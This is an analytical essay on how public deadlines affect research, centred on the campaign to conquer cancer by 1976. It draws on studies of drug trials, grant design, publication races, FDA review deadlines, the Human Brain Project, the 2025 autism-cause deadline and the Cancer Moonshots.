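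Some evidence comes from a study of 5,516 rules proposed by US federal agencies, which completed 80% of those with a deadline set by Congress and 66% of the others. The deadlines may not explain the difference, because Congress probably sets them for the rules it cares about most. They are also easier to enforce than most research deadlines, because Congress can call an agency's officials to explain a delay. And there is almost no risk that a rule will prove impossible to write.

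## Using a deadline to raise money: cancer by 1976

The people who proposed conquering cancer by 1976 were trying to increase the budget for cancer research. Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, had spent years persuading Congress to pay for medical research, mostly through powerful friends on the committees that control spending. By 1969 those friends were gone, and funding was no longer growing rapidly. The National Cancer Institute received 19% of the money Congress gave NIH in fiscal 1961, according to figures McKenzie (1971) compiled for Congress in *Federal Support of Cancer Research*. By fiscal 1970 its share had fallen to 13%, and a spending cap left it with $181 million, about $4 million less than the year before.

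Rettig, who interviewed more than sixty people for his history of the campaign, writes that a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb helped Lasker settle on a new approach. Garb wanted the government to make a cure for cancer a national goal, as it had done with space flight. Lasker gave copies of the book to her friends and helped set up a Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, with Garb as one of its chairmen.

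On December 9, 1969, the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times headlined "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN CURE CANCER". Luke Quinn, Lasker's lobbyist in Washington, wrote the text. He begged Nixon to remember the 318,000 Americans who had died of cancer the previous year "as you agonize over the Budget". He proposed the deadline by asking, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

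Senator Yarborough, who chaired the Senate's health committee, wanted to spend a billion dollars a year on cancer research. He remembered experts testifying that this would bring an understanding of the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. In March 1970 he set his panel of experts a date of 1976, only six years away. By the estimate he remembered, the cure would have come around 1980, even if the whole billion had arrived at once. The panel's formal mandate named no year. According to the Cancer History Project, it also asked the panel to examine "the prospect for success", which left open whether a cure was close.

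Quinn asked a friend, Representative John Rooney, to introduce the resolution in the House for a "national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rooney was one of the most feared budget cutters in Congress, so his support made the cause look respectable to people who disliked spending. The House adopted the resolution on July 15, 1970, and the Senate followed on August 28 with an amendment, which the House accepted on September 30. It was a concurrent resolution, a statement of opinion that does not go to the president and has no legal force. It said that Congress should appropriate "the funds necessary" but provided no money.

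McKenzie lists several resolutions by other members of Congress from the same months that called for curing and controlling cancer "within this decade", with funding of at least $650 million a year. Another asked for a billion dollars a year for ten years. All of them stayed in committee. The resolution that passed had the earliest deadline and didn't specify a cost, though Rooney's seniority may have mattered more than either.

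### Why nobody objected

Rettig found nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute, the American Cancer Society or Yarborough's panel who called the resolution's language "preposterous", and the scientific community was silent too.

Politicians gave up nothing by voting for the resolution, because it created no agency and committed no particular sum. An opponent would have gained nothing by defeating it and would have appeared opposed to fighting cancer.

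The scientists' silence is harder to explain, because many of them doubted that a major advance was near. Rettig's account of the following year's debate suggests some reasons. Their budgets were tight, and some expected that more money for cancer would mean more for everyone. If they argued that money could not buy a cure, they raised the question of whether it bought any progress at all. They also looked self-interested if they complained that cancer was getting too much.

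They were willing to fight over other things. When the panel proposed taking the National Cancer Institute out of NIH, the NIH director, Robert Marston, immediately told a reporter he opposed it, and medical schools and scientific societies campaigned hard to stop it. A separate agency threatened them directly, which an implausible date did not yet do.

Anyone challenging the date could have cited the panel's own scientific report. It quoted one member who thought that the long-term future might belong to immunologists and geneticists, but that the immediate future belonged mainly to the surgeon. According to the report, removing more tissue offered "relatively little prospect of major advances." A reader who combined these opinions would not have expected cancer to be conquered in six years. But the scientists finished this part of the report in November 1970, nearly two months after the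 panel had settled its main recommendations, and Congress never examined it closely.

A more modest target was available. About one in three cancer patients survived for five years, and the American Cancer Society claimed that earlier diagnosis and better use of existing treatments could raise this to one in two. Reaching that by 1976 would have needed no new discoveries. But it would have made a poor slogan, because it meant admitting that half of all patients would still die within five years.

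### A space agency for cancer

Garb had drawn three lessons from the space programme: set a clear goal, give it to an independent agency that reports to the president, and use money to attract scientists. The 1976 deadline made this model more appealing because the usual way of funding medical research looked too slow.

NIH supported most of its outside research through grants. Under a grant, a scientist proposes a question, other scientists judge the proposal, and the winner follows the results wherever they lead. Under a contract, the agency decides what work it wants and pays someone to do it. Having only six years made it tempting to use contracts to exploit existing leads instead of waiting for better ones. Garb's book had argued for this approach. Elmer Bobst, a drug-company executive on the panel, told the other members to pick the most promising leads and concentrate the money on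 them.

The panel had 26 members, divided about equally between medical experts and lay people. Its chairman, Benno Schmidt, ran a New York investment firm. Yarborough opened the first meeting, on June 29, by suggesting that the conquest of cancer by 1976 would be a fitting tribute to the Bicentennial. The staff director, Robert Sweek, had managed a nuclear reactor programme at the Atomic Energy Commission. He sent the members material on the advantages of NASA's independence. Yarborough's talk of 1976, Rooney's resolution and the pressure for a NASA-style agency all encouraged what Rettig calls a "crash program mentality".

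When someone canvassed the panel on September 18, only five members, a minority, wanted to take cancer research out of NIH. Schmidt set out to persuade the scientists and Lasker her friends, and by October 7 the panel had accepted Schmidt's draft, which proposed an independent National Cancer Authority. The panel did not consult the leaders of NIH or the health department before reaching this conclusion.

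The argument over contracts ended less clearly. "We fudged the issue," one panel member told Rettig. In October, Science magazine reported that Sweek wanted a national plan carried out mostly through contracts, and that he ridiculed projects justified only by the researcher's interest. Four of the panel's scientists complained. Schmidt and the scientists then went through the draft line by line, removed phrases such as "centralized control" and added a defence of freedom in basic research. The final version recommended both generous grants and central administration.

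The date helped people who already wanted these changes. The National Cancer Institute had been expanding its contract research since the early 1960s. By McKenzie's figures, the number of research grants it awarded fell from 1,914 in fiscal 1962 to 1,182 in 1970, while contracts rose from 107 to 566. In 1970, contracts made up 38% of combined spending on grants and contracts. Frank Rauscher, who became the institute's director in 1972, put their share at half in 1972 and 45% in 1974, although he may have counted some kinds of contract that McKenzie left out. If the figures are comparable, the campaign brought a shift towards contracts that partly reversed within two years.

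Congress never created the separate agency. In July 1971 the Senate voted 79 to 1 for a compromise bill to create an independent cancer agency inside NIH, with a director reporting to the president, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Conquest of Cancer Act* (2021). The House resisted even this compromise. Under the final National Cancer Act, the institute stayed in NIH, but the president would appoint its director, and it could send its budget request directly to the White House budget office. NIH and the health department could comment on the request but not change it.

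### What Nixon promised

Many people remember Richard Nixon as the president who promised to cure cancer by the Bicentennial. His main statements from 1971 don't support this.

In his State of the Union address on January 22, 1971, President Nixon asked Congress for another $100 million to pay for an "intensive campaign" to cure cancer. He said the country should make the same kind of effort that had split the atom and taken man to the Moon. He promised to ask for more money if researchers could use it effectively, but he set no date for the cure.

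Three weeks later, Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, told an association of medical colleges that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. Even the shortest of these would have meant 1981. David also ruled out "an AEC or NASA for cancer". Nixon had himself used the Moon as a comparison, but in a message to Congress on February 18 he warned of the feasibility risk and explained why the comparison was poor. He said the space programme had not needed new theoretical breakthroughs, but most biomedical research did, and money often could not force them.

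In his May statement, which asked Americans for patience, Nixon again gave no date and warned that "more money alone will not be enough". He signed the National Cancer Act on December 23. According to Rettig, the law required the institute to draw up a five-year plan for its programme but set no year for a cure. At the signing, Nixon said he hoped, without naming a date, that people would look back on the law as his administration's most significant action.

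People could understandably have attributed the 1976 date to Nixon. Quinn's advertisement had printed Nixon's name in capital letters above an assurance that he could cure cancer, and Nixon invoked the Moon landing, which had a famous deadline. Yarborough, who had talked about 1976 more than almost anyone, lost his party's primary in 1970 and had left the Senate before Nixon gave his address.

The Cancer Letter blames the promise on the Act's most optimistic boosters, which is closer to the record. But even Quinn only suggested that the country should "try" to meet the date. Separately, and without giving a year, he said that top researchers had no doubt the answer could be found and that the cancer specialist Sidney Farber believed "we are so close to a cure". A newspaper reader could easily have combined these assurances with the 1976 goal and taken them as a promise of a cure by that year,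 though nobody had quite made one.

### How much of the money the date explains

The table gives the budgets, in millions of dollars, of the National Cancer Institute and the other NIH research institutes. The figures come from two tables in Rettig's book, and those for the other institutes end in 1976.

| Fiscal year | Cancer | Heart and lung | General medical sciences | Other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
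| 1971 | 233 | 195 | 160 | 595 |
| 1972 | 379 | 233 | 173 | 682 |
| 1973 | 492 | 300 | 183 | 738 |
| 1974 | 527 | 290 | 168 | 760 |
| 1975 | 692 | 325 | 187 | 840 |
| 1976 | 762 | 370 | 187 | 882 |
| 1977 | 815 | – | – | – |
| Rise, 1971–76 | 227% | 90% | 17% | 48% |

The cancer budget more than tripled from 1971 to 1976. The cancer institute also received $154 million for three extra months in 1976, when the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October. Consumer prices rose by about 40% over the same five years. The budget of the institute for general medical sciences, which paid for much of the basic research, rose by less than that, so it could buy less in 1976 than in 1971. Campaigners had insisted that money for cancer should not come at the expense of other research, and they later argued that nobody could prove it had.

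Heart disease is the best comparison. It killed about three times as many Americans as cancer and had influential supporters, including Lasker, but no campaign to conquer it by the Bicentennial. If the cancer budget had grown only as fast as the heart and lung budget, it would have reached about $442 million in 1976 instead of $762 million. The $320 million difference, about 60% of the increase since 1971, needs an explanation specific to cancer.

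This comparison gives only a rough estimate of what the cancer campaign achieved. In 1972 Congress passed a heart research law modelled on the cancer law, so the campaign probably raised the heart budget too. The comparison would then understate the campaign's effect. But if the growth in cancer funding held back the heart budget, the comparison overstates how much new money the campaign brought to medical research.

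The date can explain only part of what the campaign achieved, and probably a small part. Nixon's extra $100 million, for instance, began when his budget director, George Shultz, asked in December 1970 whether the government was spending enough on research. He was told that NIH could use another $50 million to $100 million. NIH officials had roughly decided to give $20 million of it to cancer, $20 million to heart disease and the rest to other work.

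White House aides recommended giving all of it to cancer. They knew that Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to introduce a bill based on the panel's report, and they did not want him to lead on such a popular issue. Prominent Republicans on the panel had also been lobbying the president, including Bobst, one of his closest friends. Rettig does not cite the 1976 deadline as a factor in this decision.

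Later funding increases had other causes too. When support for the bill weakened in the spring of 1971, the advice columnist Ann Landers helped revive it with a column in newspapers across the country. After the law passed, the institute's right to bypass NIH meant that no official below the White House budget office could weigh cancer against other diseases. In the spring of 1976, the Senate rejected a motion to remove this right.

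The deadline is most likely to have mattered in 1970, before the panel had reported or there was a bill to vote on. A few months after adopting Rooney's resolution, Congress raised the institute's budget by $53 million, or 29%, with most of the increase going to the search for cancer viruses. But McKenzie attributes the increase to questions about priorities, raised mainly by people directly involved in cancer research. They had been complaining about the previous year's cuts, and would have had reason to do so even without a deadline.

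The panel kept 1976 in its report as a target for spending, but called for the cure "at the earliest possible time". It asked for $400 million in fiscal 1972, rising to between $800 million and $1 billion in 1976. Congress came within $40 million of the $800 million. Yarborough had expected cures after ten years of spending $1 billion a year, but under the panel's plan annual spending would at best reach $1 billion in 1976, the year the cures were due.

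### The criticism of 1975 and 1976

In 1975 the journalist Daniel Greenberg used the National Cancer Institute's own data to argue that survival rates had barely improved since the 1950s. The institute agreed the data were correct but replied that they gave an incomplete picture. Figures that campaigners had used were consistent with Greenberg's argument. Rettig reports that by the late 1950s one patient in three lived for five years after treatment, and the American Cancer Society still gave the same figure in 1971.

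This was good evidence that progress had been slow before the Act, but weak evidence about the Act's effects. Nixon signed the law in December 1971, so nobody who became ill after that could reach five-year survival until December 1976. Even a superb treatment discovered in 1973 would hardly have changed the figures by the Bicentennial. Nobody had specified how to judge whether cancer had been conquered, and five-year survival, the measure both sides were using, took too long to show results by the deadline.

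Rauscher had set out the case for the programme in January 1975, in an article that The Cancer Letter has republished with comments by the oncologist Otis Brawley. Rauscher did not claim that a cure was near. He wrote that the death rate from breast cancer, the most common cancer in American women, had not fallen significantly in 35 years. His examples of progress were mostly better ways of finding and treating particular cancers:

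- In a trial with about 1,700 breast cancer patients, women whose lymph nodes appeared to be free of cancer did as well after two years with removal of the breast alone as with the much more disfiguring radical mastectomy.
- In another trial, women took a drug or a placebo after breast surgery. Among those who had not reached menopause, the cancer returned in 1 of 30 who took the drug and 11 of 37 who took the placebo.
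- Combinations of surgery, radiation and drugs had brought three-year survival to 60% in Wilms' tumour, a kidney cancer of children, and to nearly 100% in some early stages.
- Among 31,000 women whom doctors had screened for breast cancer, deaths from the disease fell by a third over five years.

The early treatment results were encouraging, but the first two trials had followed patients for only about two years, and cancer can return much later. Of the four results, only the screening one counted deaths over five years. Rauscher described it in January 1975, so the women must have entered the study by early 1970, before Congress adopted the 1976 date. The new programme could therefore take credit only for spreading the screening method.

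Brawley thinks the institute spread the method too quickly. From 1972 the institute and the American Cancer Society paid for a network of centres that planned to screen up to 270,000 women a year, although radiologists had little training in reading the X-rays and pathologists had little training in judging the tissue samples. A pathologist later reviewed 506 of the smallest growths found by the centres. Sixty-six were neither invasive cancer nor the early form that stays inside the milk ducts. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy. The pressure to show results may have contributed to this haste, but no one has shown that the 1976 date did.

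Other problems emerged in 1976. According to Rettig, federal auditors found that the programme's first 17 comprehensive cancer centres were poorly spread across the country and had not become places for demonstrating the latest methods. In May the head of the institute's research on cancer-causing chemicals, Umberto Saffiotti, resigned, complaining of too few staff and too much bureaucracy. Rauscher left on November 1. In a farewell interview he said that the programme would be "OK" as long as Schmidt stayed in charge.

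By then Schmidt chaired the panel that oversaw the programme for the president, and he no longer sounded like a campaigner. In his 1977 report he wrote that "we are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer". He defended basic research and acknowledged the limits of contracts. He was sure that scientists could eventually solve the problem, but he would not put "either a date or a price tag" on the conquest of cancer. Rettig asked, but did not decide, whether the campaigners had deceived the public in 1970 or had not understood how hard the problem was.

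## How deadlines change what gets studied

A deadline can change which projects get money even if nobody works any harder. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A has a 60% chance of succeeding within four years. Project B would be worth ten times as much if it succeeded, but has only a 5% chance of succeeding within four years and a 40% chance within twelve.

With a four-year deadline, A's expected value is 60% of 1, or 0.6, and B's is 5% of 10, or 0.5, so the funder picks A. Over twelve years, B's expected value rises to 4, while A's cannot exceed 1 even if A is certain to succeed. By picking A, the funder gains 0.1 in expected value at the deadline but gives up at least 3 over twelve years.

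The choice favors A even more strongly if the funder mainly wants something to announce. A is twelve times as likely as B to succeed by the deadline, so a funder who gets the same credit for any success would pick A even if B were worth 1,000.

A short deadline can still be right. If the result will be useless after four years, it doesn't matter that B might succeed later. A funder who starts with A may also be able to turn to B afterwards, so that B is delayed by four years rather than lost. But the delay can become permanent if the people who understood B have left for other work by then.

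The campaign against cancer cannot be compared with an identical one that had no 1976 deadline, so there is no direct way to see which projects the deadline displaced. The best evidence comes from studies of other time limits, some of which resemble a public deadline more than others.

### Drug companies and slow trials

To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. This takes much more time if the patients would have lived for years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials whose results appeared in 2011. A company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body. The National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

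Companies have a reason to avoid long trials. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies typically apply for it before testing the drug on patients, so each extra year of trials loses them a year of sales without competition. Managers may also care too little about distant profits, whatever the patent rules. The three economists could not tell how much each factor mattered.

They counted the cancer trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and compared them with how long patients survived.

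| Patients in the trial | Alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | – | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | about 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | – | about 500 |

Early cancers may attract fewer trials because they offer fewer promising ideas, or because dying patients are more willing to try new drugs. Budish and his co-authors tested these explanations using leukaemia and other blood cancers, for which regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. Trials of these drugs can be short even if patients live for a long time. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. For patients with very poor survival, whose trials would be short anyway, blood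 cancers attracted about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

Having fewer trials for patients who survive longer doesn't by itself show a distortion, because a sensible public funder would also prefer quick results, other things being equal. Economists therefore compared public and private trials. Patient groups with five-year survival 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer publicly financed trials and about 13% fewer privately financed ones. The difference suggests that companies avoid slow projects more than the public interest requires. About half the trials had no information on who paid, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing information was related to survival.

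The time limit seems to matter most for prevention. By the time of the study, US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. In every case, either the public had paid for the main trials or regulators had let the company measure an outcome that appears sooner than cancer itself. Makers of the cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with HPV, the virus that causes the disease, instead of waiting to see whether tumours developed.

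Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans who developed cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because slow trials had discouraged research. The figure is very rough, and it includes everything society would gain from faster trials, only part of which comes from correcting companies' bias.

Like a public deadline, a patent's expiry date is known in advance and makes a late result worth less. But a company automatically loses sales for every year of delay, while an official who misses a public deadline may lose nothing. A public deadline would probably need a comparable penalty to affect the choice of projects as much.

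### Scientists with permission to fail

Most academic scientists have to renew their funding. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding biology research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funded scientists for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. NIH grants usually had shorter review cycles, paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, and were difficult to renew if it failed.

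The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. After their appointments, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops from people who had moved from projects like A to projects like B.

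HHMI also gives its scientists more money and prestige, both of which could increase their citations. It chooses them for their promise, which their past papers may not fully reflect. The study therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from having more time.

No one had announced a date or a result in either group, so this is less like a public deadline than the patent study is. But it may be closer to everyday life for scientists on a long mission. A laboratory working toward the Moonshot's 2047 target might have to renew its grants four or five times before then. If each renewal depends on quick results, researchers may choose short projects even though the public deadline is distant.

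### Racing to publish first

Time pressure can also change how carefully scientists do the work they have chosen. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits this question because a public database records when researchers finished each structure and how well their model fits the experimental data.

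Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before they started, such as which organism a protein came from, to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to finish the high-ranked structures. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is a large gap.

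To check whether important proteins are just harder to work out, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell with importance in these groups too, but by less than in other groups, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

In a survey experiment, structural biologists imagined having a project with promising early results. Some were told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that a rival was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring about 3% lower on a list of six precautions. Only 309 of roughly 3,000 scientists completed the survey, and what they said they would do may differ from what they actually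 do.

Later teams usually repaired the rushed work, but they generally had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. In the meantime, the poorer structures were less useful, and more than a third of them fell short of the resolution that drug designers are thought to need.

A rival creates a kind of deadline, but nobody knows its date, and missing it means losing most of the credit. This is most like a public deadline in a race between countries or companies. Hill and Stein also point out that rushing lowers quality only if quality comes from steady effort. When a project depends on a sudden breakthrough, a few more months of careful work may make no difference.

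### Approving drugs just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has public deadlines for reviewing new drugs and is accountable for meeting them. Until 1992 it could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies large fees in return for faster decisions. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for the most urgent. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

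In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data, and the researchers published corrected figures in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline (about 13) were later withdrawn or given the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). Carpenter admitted having missed four or five warnings, which is a lot relative to these totals.

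A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Once the six-month deadline was in force, an urgent drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen by more than 90%. Before the deadlines existed, there was no similar pattern at six months.

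The same paper again linked last-minute approvals to later safety problems. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a serious new warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that reviewers ran out of time to settle the wording of labels and plan how to manage risks.

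The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. One possible explanation is that reviewers need longer to judge drugs with worrying side effects, so these drugs are more often still under review at the deadline and would have caused safety problems whenever they were approved.

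The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make the decisions worse. Even if both effects are real, faster approval may have helped more patients than it harmed. Of the four cases, the FDA's is the closest in form to a public deadline. But its reviewers were judging finished research and could always meet the date by making a decision, which scientists looking for a cure can't do.

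### The search for cancer viruses

The Special Virus Cancer Program was an ambitious attempt to direct basic research at a chosen result. The National Cancer Institute started it in 1964 to look for viruses that cause leukaemia, and later extended it to other cancers. The managers hoped to find the viruses and then make vaccines against them, which was reasonable because scientists already knew that viruses could cause cancer in chickens, mice and cats.

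The managers planned the steps from virus to vaccine on flow charts and contracted laboratories to carry them out. Many supporters of the 1976 date favoured this approach. In fiscal 1973 the programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts, according to the Cancer History Project (1974). The average was about $320,000 per contract, and the total was nearly 9% of the institute's budget.

Other scientists increasingly complained about the programme, and the institute's advisory board asked a nine-member committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to examine it. The committee concluded in 1974 that the programme deserved to continue but needed drastic changes, according to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. The committee recommended funding most of the work through grants, spreading the money among more scientists and changing the groups that reviewed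 proposals, and the board agreed.

Contracts were also slower than grants. According to The Cancer Letter, Rauscher, the institute's director, told the president's cancer panel that it took 12 to 14 months to fund a promising new lead through a contract and nine months through a grant. A detailed plan may help a manager get through known steps quickly, but it's less useful when nobody has thought of the most important step yet.

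The programme never found the viruses its managers expected to explain most human cancers, because most human cancers don't have a viral cause. Its defenders reply that it led to a more valuable discovery. In 1976, the year of the Bicentennial deadline, Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had a close relative in the DNA of healthy birds. The virus had evidently picked up the gene from its host. Scientists later found many such genes in human cells, where damage to them can cause cancer without any virus. Varmus and Bishop won a Nobel Prize for their discovery in 1989.

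The programme had paid for some of this work and had supplied laboratories with viruses and other standard materials, so the money was not wasted. But this defence also partly supports Zinder's committee, because the discovery was not the one planned in the flow charts. Varmus and Bishop also had ordinary grants, and other scientists might have found the genes just as soon if more such grants had been available, though there was no comparison programme to test this.

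The effect on research outside the programme is also hard to measure. The Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria said on national television that the cancer effort was being funded at the expense of basic research, and members of the advisory board partly agreed, according to The Cancer Letter. Others objected that the National Cancer Institute was spending too much on basic research and too little on work that would produce results sooner. The president's panel, in a report held by the institute, called the two criticisms "opposite and equally vehement".

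The institute chose to look for viruses about five years before campaigners proposed the 1976 date, so the date cannot have caused that choice. At most, the date helped to expand the search when Congress gave it extra money for fiscal 1971.

### A human brain in ten years

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference that his team could build a detailed computer model of a human brain in ten years. He already led a group in Lausanne that was modelling a small piece of rat brain, neuron by neuron. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each of which could expect up to €1 billion over a decade.

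Many neuroscientists thought the goal of simulating a human brain by 2023 was premature. Nobody had a complete map of how the neurons in a human brain connect, or knew which details a model could safely leave out. A simulation might reproduce the activity of millions of cells without explaining how a person remembers a face. Starting from behaviour and working down to the cells might have been a better use of the money, but it would not have produced a simulated brain by the deadline.

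The dispute became public in the summer of 2014, after the project's leaders planned to remove a group of cognitive neuroscience laboratories from the core programme in the next phase. On July 7, more than 150 scientists published an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the project was too narrow and badly governed, and asked for an independent review. If the Commission did not deal with their concerns, they said, they would boycott the related projects that were supposed to supply about half the project's funding. More than 750 people eventually signed.

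The leaders answered that critics had misunderstood the project. They said it was mainly meant to develop computing tools, and that other programmes could fund most of the experiments. This is a fair defence of a technology project, but it is less convincing for one that became famous for promising to simulate the brain, since the simulation would have needed the missing experimental data.

A mediation committee under the engineer Wolfgang Marquardt reported in March 2015 and largely sided with the critics. It recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience to the core and changing how the project was run. The three-person executive committee that included Markram had already agreed to dissolve itself. Later that year Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

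The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases, medical research and a shared computing platform, but no simulation of a whole human brain. The work it did produce came largely from the broader programme that replaced the original plan, and some of it may turn out to be very useful.

The ten-year promise probably helped win the money, and the money gave one approach unusual power over the field. It is less clear whether the date itself narrowed the research. Markram believed in building the brain from its cells upward before he named a date. The leaders defended the 2014 cuts by saying the laboratories did not fit a computing project, not that they were too slow. A project with the same leader and no deadline might have made the same choice.

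### The causes of autism by September

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. set a much shorter deadline. At a cabinet meeting on April 10, 2025, he told President Trump, "By September, we will know what has caused the autism epidemic." He promised a large testing effort involving hundreds of scientists around the world.

Five months is too short for almost any new study of what causes autism. To find out whether something in pregnancy matters, researchers would ideally recruit pregnant women, record what they are exposed to and follow their children until doctors can diagnose them reliably, which often takes four years or more. The deadline left time only to reanalyse existing data or choose among findings others had already published.

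Autism also has no single cause. In studies of twins and families, genetic differences account for most of the variation in autism, and researchers have linked well over a hundred genes to it. Much of the rise in diagnoses, which Kennedy called an epidemic, comes from broader definitions and more frequent testing, though researchers disagree on whether these explain all of it.

Within weeks, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave a more realistic timetable. He hoped scientists would have funding by September and said that even preliminary results would take longer. In effect, he had turned a deadline for finding the causes into one for starting the research. NIH invited proposals in late May and gave applicants about a month to respond.

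On September 22, Trump and Kennedy announced the results at the White House. They linked autism to acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, and Trump repeatedly told pregnant women not to take it. The FDA said it would change the drug's label. It also moved to approve leucovorin, a form of folate, for some children with a folate deficiency in the brain and symptoms of autism. NIH announced 13 research projects with about $50 million in funding.

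Researchers already suspected acetaminophen. In August, Diddier Prada and colleagues (2025) had published a review of 46 earlier studies, most of which reported some link between the drug and autism or other developmental conditions. The team recommended caution but did not tell women to avoid the drug altogether, because untreated fever in pregnancy can also be dangerous.

A link of this kind can appear even if the drug is harmless, because women who take painkillers may differ from other women in their illnesses or genes. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) had tried to account for this in a study of nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden. Across all the children, autism was slightly more common among those whose mothers had used acetaminophen in pregnancy. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings whose mother had used it in one pregnancy but not another.

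Most specialists who commented rejected the White House's account. The main American association of obstetricians said the evidence did not show that acetaminophen causes autism, and continued to recommend it for pain and fever in pregnancy. Autism researchers objected that the leucovorin evidence came from a few small trials. The FDA was more careful than the president, telling doctors in a letter the same day that no one had established a causal relationship and that some studies contradicted the link.

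Kennedy missed the deadline as he originally worded it. The deadline seems to have distorted what the government announced more than what scientists then studied. Officials who needed an answer in September could present acetaminophen as one because the studies already existed. Several autism researchers who criticized the announcement were pleasantly surprised by the 13 projects, which had two to three years to examine how genes and many different exposures act together.

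## Writing a target that can be checked: the Cancer Moonshots

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had never specified what would count as finding the cause of autism, which is partly why he could present an old suspicion as the answer. The Cancer Moonshot had a vague target in 2016 and a precise one in 2022, so it shows how much difference a specified measure makes.

### A decade of progress in five years

In January 2016 President Obama put his vice president, Joe Biden, "in charge of mission control" for a new effort against cancer that aimed to make ten years' progress in five. That June, at a meeting of the National Cancer Institute's advisers, the bioinformatics researcher Lincoln Stein asked whether anyone had discussed an endpoint, like planting the flag on the Moon. Doug Lowy, the institute's acting director, replied, "Not a single achievable endpoint, no." The Cancer Letter's *The Moonshot's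 Metric for Success* (2016) reported the exchange and described the goal as "perhaps deliberately vague".

Lowy worried that with a single target, people would think the job was done once researchers reached it. Another adviser added that Biden spoke of cancer as at least 200 diseases. These are good reasons to have several targets, but they don't justify having none.

The phrase "a decade's progress" has no unit or baseline. The unit could have been the age-adjusted death rate. Shiels, Lipkowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction*, calculated that this rate fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015. At that pace, it would fall by 13% in ten years. Achieving the same reduction in five years would require a fall of about 2.8% a year.

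From 2016 to 2019 the rate fell by 2.3% a year. Five years at that pace would equal a little over eight years of the earlier progress, so on this measure the Moonshot came close to its goal. But it can hardly have caused the improvement, because its funding began in fiscal 2017 and new research usually takes years to reach patients. Counting new drugs or scientific papers instead would give a different answer, and the 2016 wording doesn't specify which measure to use.

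The budget was much more definite. In December 2016 Congress authorized $1.8 billion over seven years, two years longer than the goal allowed. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Moonshot℠*, the programme was due to get $300 million in each of the first two years, $400 million in the third and about $200 million a year after that. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cancer Moonshot* (2023) reports that Congress provided the full amount and that the law exempted it from the usual limits on discretionary spending.

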